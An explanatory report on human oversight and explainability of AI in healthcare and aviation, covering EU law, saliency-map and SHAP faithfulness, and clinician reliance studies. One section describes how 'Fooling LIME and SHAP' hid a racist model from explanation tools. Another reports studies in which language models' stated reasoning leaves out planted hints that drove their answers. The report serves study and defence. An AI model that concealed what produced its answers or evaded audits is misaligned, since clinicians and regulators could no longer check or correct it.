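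For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border control, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They would have applied from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on how a system comes to count as high-risk:

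- The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include several kinds of police work.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because EU product safety laws cover them, such as many medical devices.

A product already on the market when the new requirements start to apply to it can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus also weakened organisations' duty to train staff. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support that learning. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the competence that Article 26 requires.

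### What the affected person can ask

Articles 13 and 14 help the people who use a system, while Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation to explain it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. To have this right, the person must consider the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. EU or national law can restrict the right.

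Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, so it excludes most AI in medical devices. Such AI becomes high-risk through Article 6(1), the route for products that other safety laws cover, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025). If a hospital's AI misses a tumour on a scan, the patient therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn what part the AI played.

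Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A patient who waited too long in an emergency department could therefore have a right to an explanation that the patient with the missed tumour lacks. This difference comes from how the Act classifies products and is hard to justify from the patients' point of view.

It is also unclear when the right takes effect in practice. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page, because it is outside the chapter whose rules the EU postponed. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in a postponed part of the Act, so the right may have little effect before December 2027.

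The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives some people a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 matters only where someone has no such right. The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

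A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment rated the customer as a poor credit risk. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

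The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. FDA asks only for disclosures that help a professional judge the advice, and FSMB only for a reasonable interpretation. The Court also ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the company must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

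The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. When a physician makes her own decision with help from an AI, the patient will normally have to ask her for reasons instead. An organisation might try to avoid the GDPR by having an employee approve every output. The Court had already made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

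### Aviation: explanations that fit the situation

The AI Act affects air traffic control indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. The European Parliament and Council corrected the aviation law in 2026 so that this obligation applies fully. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing its own approach to AI for several years.

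In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA classifies systems by how they share work and authority with a person:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or supports a choice | Decides and acts, with full authority |
| 2 | Works with the person as a team, and in the more advanced form makes some decisions | Directs or supervises the AI and can take over |
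| 3 | Decides and acts largely by itself | Steps in only after an alert, or not at all |

A program that warns an air traffic controller about two converging aircraft would be at Level 1. If it chose new headings and sent them to the pilots while the controller watched, it would probably be in the more advanced part of Level 2. She could then answer only for how well she supervised, whereas at Level 1 she can answer for the instruction she gave. Supervising well may also be harder when she rarely has to intervene.

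EASA wants explanations to suit the person, the task and the time available. An air traffic controller who has a minute to separate two aircraft may need only their predicted distance apart and the seconds remaining. She should be able to request more detail when there is time. EASA treats engineers' and accident investigators' needs separately, since they can study a much fuller account afterwards.

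EASA and FDA respond differently when a professional has little time to decide. FDA concludes that the professional cannot review the advice properly, so it keeps authority over the software. EASA asks for an explanation short enough to use, and also requires the system to be checked before it enters service.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn its guidance into more formal specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general specifications to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal is not binding by itself, and whether its rules on explanation suit a control room will depend partly on the second.

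### Blame without control

All these rules assume that the person who answers for a decision had some control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish questions this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

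One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. They made serious errors, but Elish thinks that blaming them leaves out how automation had shaped their job. It did most of the flying, so they had little practice at flying manually when they suddenly had to.

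Hospitals could put physicians in the same position. Even with the second Epic model, staff would have to deal with more than 20 alerts to find one new case of sepsis. A physician who dismisses 30 false alarms and then a real one has made a mistake, and a medical board can discipline her for it. But someone else chose the product, set the threshold and decided how many patients she would look after. If the investigation covers only her actions, the hospital has little reason to change those choices, and the next physician may make the same mistake.

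In Elish's cases, the person who answers for the system is the one with the least power to fix it, whereas in the accountability vacuum that Agyei describes, nobody clearly answers for it. An organisation can have both problems if it never decides who is responsible for monitoring the system and then blames the physician after an accident.

Elish's argument supports holding a physician responsible for what she had the information, time and authority to prevent, and holding the hospital or developer responsible for the rest. A physician who never looks at her patient because the score is low is still responsible for that failure, because she could have looked. FSMB's requests to hospitals would move toward this division of responsibility, but they are not binding.

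### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some emphasise that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors.

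He argues that such a policy can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. Suppose an agency wants to use an opaque score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Critics object that the score is often wrong. The agency replies that a social worker makes every decision, and the objection seems answered even if nobody has checked whether social workers notice wrong scores. When a child comes to harm, the agency and the developer can both blame the social worker.

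Before adopting the system, Green would make the agency show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This keeps human oversight but requires testing it like any other safety measure.

A flawed system with a reviewer is often safer than the same system without one, as defenders of oversight can argue. But Green's point is about whether to adopt the system at all, when the alternative may be to have the social worker decide without the score. His proposal would also take time and money, and a hospital might delay a useful system while it gathered the evidence. The delay seems easier to justify where a mistake could kill someone than where staff can reverse it the next day.

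Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a method that might help with such a choice, although they write about advanced AI systems in general. They argue that people must understand a decision well enough before anyone can hold them accountable for it. In their method, the decision-maker states what she understands and supports this with evidence that she can explain it, make predictions from it and challenge it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters. They tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested whether it measures a real person's understanding. A hospital committee could write such a statement before buying a system, but a physician would not have time to write one for every patient.

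### Justifying a decision that used an opaque system

The objections are strongest when the system effectively makes the decision. If it has only a limited role, the physician may be able to justify her decision without understanding how the system works. Suppose she sends a pneumonia patient home because he is breathing normally, his blood tests are good and his wife will watch him overnight. The network also gave him a low risk score. Her other reasons would support the decision without that score, so she can answer for it in full.

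The FDA's fourth criterion rests on a similar idea, that the professional should not rely primarily on the software. But a score that never changes a decision does no good. If the patient looked borderline and the physician sent him home because of the low score, her other reasons were not enough. She would then need good evidence from testing, or some insight into how the network reached the score, to justify trusting it.

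A hospital can limit the system's role without making it useless by using its scores only to add caution. A high score could prompt a physician to admit a patient she would otherwise have sent home, but a low score could not justify a discharge. This rule would have made the asthma error much less dangerous, because physicians could not have used a low score as a reason to send an asthmatic patient home. The hospital would admit more patients, some of them unnecessarily, and would lose the savings that the pneumonia project was meant to produce.

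The rule also depends on what physicians do when the system gives no warning. If they come to expect a warning about every dangerous case, they may take the lack of one as reassurance, and the system will still have influenced the decision.

Sometimes the system has a large role by design. In the Swedish breast screening trial, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. A radiologist who read one alone could answer for what she saw, but not for the lack of a second reader who might have seen more. The programme's designers chose to let the score decide this for thousands of women, so they have to justify that choice, and they can do so only with evidence about how the whole programme performs.

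## Do the explanations describe what the system did?

Questioning a system helps a physician only if its answers are true. If an explanation wrongly attributed an asthmatic patient's low pneumonia score to his normal blood tests, she might check the tests and trust the score. The score alone would be safer, because she might at least be suspicious of it.

Nobody can look up the correct explanation of an opaque model's output, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input or the model and check whether the prediction or the explanation changes as it should. If an explanation attributes a prediction mostly to a patient's breathing rate, changing that rate should change the prediction. If researchers erase what a model has learned, the explanation of its output should change too.

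Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether it sounds sensible to an expert. Physicians would have found a faithful explanation of the asthma rule absurd, and that would have alerted them to the error.

### Heat maps

The best-known tests of heat maps changed the model to see whether the maps would change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognises objects in photographs and made heat maps meant to show which parts of a bird picture influenced its output. Then they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until it could no longer recognise anything. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, so they could not have described what the network had learned about birds. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM,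 passed because their maps clearly changed.

Some methods gave mixed results. A gradient measures how much the network's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. One method multiplies this by the pixel's brightness:

heat at pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel and S is the network's score. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its heat is zero whatever the network has learned. The map of a white digit on a black background therefore keeps the digit's shape even when the gradients are random. In the bird picture, the random weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but a person could still make out the bird in the map.

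Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers argue that if explanations stay the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses of a set of CT scans, those explanations cannot show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

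*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the 2018 results depend on the pictures used. When a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are weak evidence against a method. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture and trained networks to use only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this test by highlighting the object that the network used. The 2018 tests may have been too harsh on some methods. They were also lenient in one respect, since a method can pass if its maps depend on the model, even if they describe it wrongly.

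Radiologists care more about whether the map marks the disease. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists' own markings on chest X-rays, covering ten common conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. GradCAM did best, but the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark, as *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports. It adds that Arun and colleagues, who tested eight methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung, also urged caution. Maps can also be scored by how often their hottest point falls inside the area experts marked. On mammograms, GradCAM scored 0.41 out of 1 on this measure, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*.

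A map may match the radiologists' markings poorly because it is wrong about the network, or because the network is using something other than the disease. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, because that hospital treats sicker patients. A faithful map would highlight the label and score zero for agreement with the radiologists. So these studies show that radiologists should not use the maps to locate disease, but are weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the network.

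A more direct test shows the network only the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measures how much of the original prediction returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays. The best method scored 0.735, and a random choice of pixels scored 0.683. GradCAM scored 0.594, and two related methods scored about 0.49, although their maps had looked more focused and easier to understand. The researchers advise caution about the measure. An X-ray with most of its pixels missing is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network's response may reveal little about how it processes a complete X-ray.

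Developers often skip such tests. The mammography review found 14 studies of explanation methods, and five of them checked only whether the explanations looked plausible. None measured how the explanations affected radiologists' work.

### Why two methods can give different reasons

Even when two methods both work as intended, they can give different reasons for the same output. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk of deteriorating from her breathing rate alone, giving 30% if she is breathing fast and 5% if she isn't. In the patient records, one patient in five breathes fast, so the average prediction is 10%. The records also list blood oxygen, which the model ignores, and the patients with low oxygen are exactly the ones who breathe fast.

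A new patient has both signs, and the model predicts 30%. SHAP has to divide the extra 20 points between the two inputs. When it fills in a missing value, it can draw on all patients or only on patients who resemble this one:

| Inputs known | Gaps filled from all patients | Gaps filled from similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Fast breathing | 30% | 30% |
| Low oxygen | 10% | 30% |
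| Both | 30% | 30% |
| **Share for breathing** | **20 points** | **10 points** |
| **Share for oxygen** | **0 points** | **10 points** |

The columns differ when only low oxygen is known. If the missing breathing rate is filled in from all patients, it is usually normal, so the prediction stays at the average. If it is filled in from patients with low oxygen, who all breathe fast, the prediction rises to 30% and oxygen gets half the credit. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, the first method gives credit only to inputs the model uses. The second also gives credit to inputs correlated with those.

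*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Filling gaps with values from all patients works better for finding what would change a prediction. For scientific discovery, splitting the credit among correlated inputs can be better, because an input the model doesn't use may still matter in the disease.

A physician at the bedside usually wants to know what the model used. Suppose she discovers that the oxygen sensor had slipped off the patient's finger. The chart that gives oxygen 10 points would lead her to expect a much lower risk after she corrects the reading, but the prediction would stay at 30%. She can check this by entering the correct reading and running the model again. The result is faithful because it comes from the model itself, but it covers only the change she tried.

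In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they met disagreements like this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that they have little evidence about which explanation to trust, and proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more often. But two methods can agree and both be wrong. An opinion article in Communications of the ACM warns that people with no way to settle a disagreement between explanations may pick the one that fits what they already believed. A physician who did this would become more confident without learning anything about the system.

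### Hiding a biased model

Filling gaps from all patients also has a drawback, because it means running the model on patients who do not exist, such as one with low oxygen and calm breathing. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They used data on 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and built a model that rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. They then tried to keep the model's use of race from showing up in explanations from SHAP and from LIME, a related method that fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of one person's data.

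The altered copies usually look different from real people. The researchers trained a second model to tell them apart and combined everything into one system:

- If the data look like a real person, give the racist model's answer.
- If the data look altered, give a harmless model's answer.

The harmless model used an invented input unrelated to race. Applied to the combined system, LIME ranked that input first for every defendant in the test set. The version built to fool SHAP kept race out of first place for 84% of defendants. For real defendants, the predictions of the version built to fool LIME still always matched those of the racist model, and the predictions of the SHAP version matched in 91% of cases.

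Most developers of medical systems have no reason to mount this attack, and it would take deliberate effort. It matters most when a company supplies both the system and the explanations meant to reassure a regulator. Researchers have since worked on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). Validating the system is another defence. Comparing the scores of Black and White defendants would have revealed the bias at once, without an explanation of any single score.

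### Reasons that a language model writes

A large language model's stated reasons can also leave out what produced its answer. Many newer models write a long reasoning trace before they respond. Researchers often test a model's reasons by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a line stating that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasons mention it. If the question is medical and the reasons mention only the patient's symptoms, they leave out the probable cause of the answer.

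In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in general knowledge and science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in their tests was faithful by this measure in as few as 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off.

Both models are now old, and neither test was medical. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) planted hints in 100 questions styled after the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, they chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still followed it in 80%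 of cases. The researchers searched for mentions with a program that looks for typical wording, so they may have missed a few subtle ones.

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model quote the parts of the question that its reasoning relied on. They then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about one time in ten, which they take as a sign that the stated reasons often did not matter. This evidence is weaker than the hint test, because a good physician who diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a cloudy X-ray would also keep the diagnosis if one of those signs were hidden.

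The most recent results come from Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two open models on 8,627 medical questions. Some versions of each question contained a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer. Others contained a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. On 1,153 of the questions, the researchers also checked whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence in the response that a user would see:

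| | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-120b | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after a made-up claim | 21% | 43% | 63% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 49% | 62% | 73% |
| Response did not mention the made-up claim | 52% | 54% | 10% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 87% | 93% | 73% |

A response that leaves out the misleading sentence may still be faithful, because the model may have ignored that sentence. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 2% of the responses that did not mention a made-up claim, but in 61% of those that did not mention an assertion. A physician who reads a response that omits the assertion cannot tell whether someone else's opinion decided the answer.

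The reasoning traces were much more informative. The two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of their traces. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another language model look for misled answers. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's traces and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound answers. It never caught more than 32% from the responses alone. But the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a hospital that buys one of these models gets less informative text.

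A trace that never mentions the misleading sentence can still pass its influence on to the answer. The researchers took 40 such traces from R1-14B, cut each one off at different points and attached the beginning to the same question without the misleading sentence. Then they had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. When the misleading sentence was a made-up claim, about the first third of the trace was typically enough to produce the wrong answer half the time. When it was an assertion, it took nearly three quarters. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer without showing where the idea had come from. Researchers disagree about whether to call this unfaithful. The omission is a problem for a physician either way, because she needs to know whether the answer rests on the patient's symptoms or on something the system was told.

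Hospital records contain accidental hints of this kind. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that staff may copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. Suppose a system reads "heart failure" in an old note and gives the same diagnosis, citing the patient's breathlessness and swollen ankles. The physician may take this as independent confirmation of her colleague's view. The risk seems greatest for notes by professionals, since GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often after an assertion from an authority, compared with only 4 points more often after one from a patient. The physician could remove the note and ask again, ideally several times because answers vary, but she would first have to suspect the note.

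### Dermatologists audit the classifiers

Explanations have worked better when experts used them to study a whole system. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five systems that judge from a photograph whether a mole or similar spot is likely to be melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Two were consumer smartphone apps.

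The researchers trained image-generating models to produce two altered versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. Both looked realistic and closely resembled the original. The researchers designed the training so that the generators would change only features that affected the classifier's output. A heat map would have been a poor way to show a difference in lighting, which affects the whole picture and has no single location to highlight.

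Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had rated as malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described in their own words how the two differed, so they could report things the researchers had not expected.

Some of the differences made medical sense. In most pairs, the dermatologists noticed a change in how dark the spot was, and the classifiers usually rated darker spots as more dangerous, as dermatologists do. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. One classifier, ModelDerm, had not been trained on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and it rated darker spots in those images as safer.

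The researchers tested the finding about pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images by computer and running all five classifiers again. Pinker images made the classifier DeepDerm give more benign ratings and the app Scanoma give more malignant ones, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. Many heat maps failed this same kind of check. The researchers had no reliable way to alter most of the other features separately, so the evidence for those is less direct.

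The audit also raised a concern about patients with dark skin, because the altered images that the classifiers rated as malignant often had darker skin around the lesion. This was most pronounced for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The altered images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting. DeGrave and colleagues find either possibility worrying, since cameras are often set up to show light skin accurately. They also accept that dermatologists may overlook patterns that have no name in medicine.

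This use of explanations works for several reasons. One altered photograph might mislead a dermatologist, but a feature that recurs across thousands of pairs is unlikely to be an accident. The dermatologists know which features matter in melanoma, and the engineers can test a suspicion by changing the images. They also have months, whereas a physician with a patient may have minutes. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, such audits give developers a chance to correct the faults. They might collect new training data or set rules for lighting.

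The audit does not require a dermatologist to vouch for any individual diagnosis. If she knows that Scanoma rates moles as more malignant in pinker photographs, she can retake a badly lit picture, but she cannot learn from the audit whether the app is right about the mole she is examining.

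## Do explanations help experts tell good advice from bad?

A physician treating a patient usually has one explanation of one output, not the thousands of examples that the dermatologists compared. Even a faithful explanation helps her only if it makes her more likely to follow the system when it is right or overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test this by comparing the decisions people make when they get a system's advice with an explanation and without one.

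### Measuring appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to appropriate reliance, because a person can raise hers just by copying a system that is usually right. Researchers can look at right and wrong advice separately instead:

share of right advice followed = times people followed right advice / times they received it

share of wrong advice rejected = times people rejected wrong advice / times they received it

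To help experts tell good advice from bad, an explanation has to raise the share of right advice they follow or the share of wrong advice they reject, without a matching fall in the other. If one share rises and the other falls, the explanation may only have made experts more trusting or more suspicious. For example, an expert who accepts everything follows all of the right advice but rejects none of the wrong advice.

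Jin, Fatehi and colleagues collected the data needed to answer this in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to read up to 25 brain scans each. Every scan showed a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the surgeons had to decide whether it was the most aggressive grade. They gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's answer, then again after seeing a heat map for the AI's answer. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

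Adding up all the surgeons' decisions gives these totals:

| Correct decisions | Surgeon alone | With the AI's answer | With the heat map too |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |
| All 759 decisions | 626 (82.5%) | 654 (86.2%) | 659 (86.8%) |

The AI's answer raised the surgeons' overall accuracy by almost four percentage points, but on the scans that the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 56% to 47%. Because there were only two possible answers, a surgeon who rejected wrong advice was always correct. The surgeons gained 36 correct decisions by following correct advice and lost eight by following wrong advice.

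A short formula shows why overall accuracy hides this loss:

overall accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

Here a is the share of decisions for which the AI was right, F is the surgeons' accuracy on those decisions, and R is their accuracy on the rest. Since a was 0.88, a one-point rise in F made up for a fall of more than seven points in R. The more accurate a system is, the more easily its users can become less vigilant without a drop in their overall accuracy.

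The surgeons could already tell good advice from bad to some extent before they saw a heat map. Their answers differed from the AI's 144 times. They deferred to the AI in 38% of the disagreements where it was right, but in 16% of those where it was wrong. To be useful, an explanation would have to widen that gap.

But physicians can't be expected to reject all wrong advice. In 2023 the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguished between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy. Suppose a system reads 95% of a certain kind of scan correctly and a physician reads 80% correctly. If they disagree and she finds nothing that settles the disagreement, her best strategy is to follow the system, even though she will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

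### Heat maps and lists of factors

After seeing the heat map, the neurosurgeons changed only 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. On the scans the AI got wrong, they corrected three mistakes and made two new ones. Jin and colleagues found that adding the heat map to the AI's answer made no significant difference to the neurosurgeons' accuracy.

The researchers had chosen this method from 16 candidates because it scored as the most faithful to the model in their tests, so a lack of faithfulness is probably not the main reason the maps failed. They think the maps failed because the maps gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. The surgeons also rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. One map for a correct answer averaged 3.1 and one for a wrong answer averaged 4.1, so a surgeon could not safely treat a poor match as a sign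 of bad advice.

This is modest evidence about wrong advice because it comes from only three scans. The surgeons had also answered twice before they saw each map, and by then they may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

A larger experiment gave clinicians deliberately bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease. The clinicians worked from written cases that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions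 alone.

In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the clinicians' accuracy was 73% in baseline cases without AI. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) on the patient safety site pslhub.org, a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

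The biased model's explanations contained clues that something was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The doctors on the pneumonia project had caught a similar error, but that error was written out as a plain rule. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone on an X-ray has to work out that the model may be using signs of old age to diagnose a lung disease.

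Lists of important factors have not done much better than heat maps. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that AI advice strongly influenced the doses doctors prescribed, but adding a simple list of important factors made no substantial difference. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which clinicians say which explanations would help them.

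### Reasons in words

Written explanations are easier to understand than a heat map, but they can also make bad advice more convincing. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* that August, in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only an AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation written by a large language model or pictures of similar conditions.

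When the AI was right, the written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone or the similar pictures did. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. So the explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. They also often made people more confident in a wrong answer.

The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence match more closely whether they were correct. That could help patients even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

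Medical students did worse in a randomised trial of 111 novices, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident when wrong as when right. Teng and colleagues conclude that for such beginners, on this task, false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good.

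Giving experts sources they can check, instead of reasons, may not stop them from relying on wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians, who did not know that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong.

### Scrambled explanations for insulin doses

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to having an explanation. Researchers can find out by keeping the advice the same and changing the explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

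Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the system's recommended dose, and then with up to ten factors that explained the recommendation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared their choices with doses set by three specialists:

| | Alone | With the recommended dose | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
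| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanation seemed to help a little, but its extra effect on the doses was not statistically significant. Clinicians with one to three years' experience accounted for most of the improvement.

In ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations, without telling the clinicians, so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. The system became less helpful and sometimes harmful, especially for the less experienced clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians did pay attention to the content of the explanations. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who noticed that the reasons made no sense and became less sure of her dose could have lowered the score without choosing a worse dose.

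The unscrambled explanations came from a method that the developers had adjusted to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a smaller dose of insulin, and the original explanation showed this as a reason to lower the next dose. Medically, it should count as a reason to raise the dose, so the developers constrained the method to show that instead. They did not change the model that recommended the dose. If that model had learned a dangerous pattern, as the pneumonia network probably had, the corrected explanation would hide it from the clinician.

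### Attention moves from the plan to the advice

An explanation can also change where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 12 ward managers and four nurses at a hospital as they considered changes to a staff schedule. A poor schedule can leave a ward without enough nurses. Each participant received six suggestions with explanations and six without. For example, a suggestion to give a nurse a day off might come with the explanation "reduction of overstaffing".

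With explanations, the median share of time participants spent looking at the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent looking at the advice and its explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence barely changed.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule. But a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" can't replace that check, because it doesn't show whether the change would leave an inexperienced team on duty together. Some of the shift in attention is unsurprising, because the explanations added text to read beside each suggestion. The researchers did not classify the suggestions as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether less attention to the schedule led to worse decisions.

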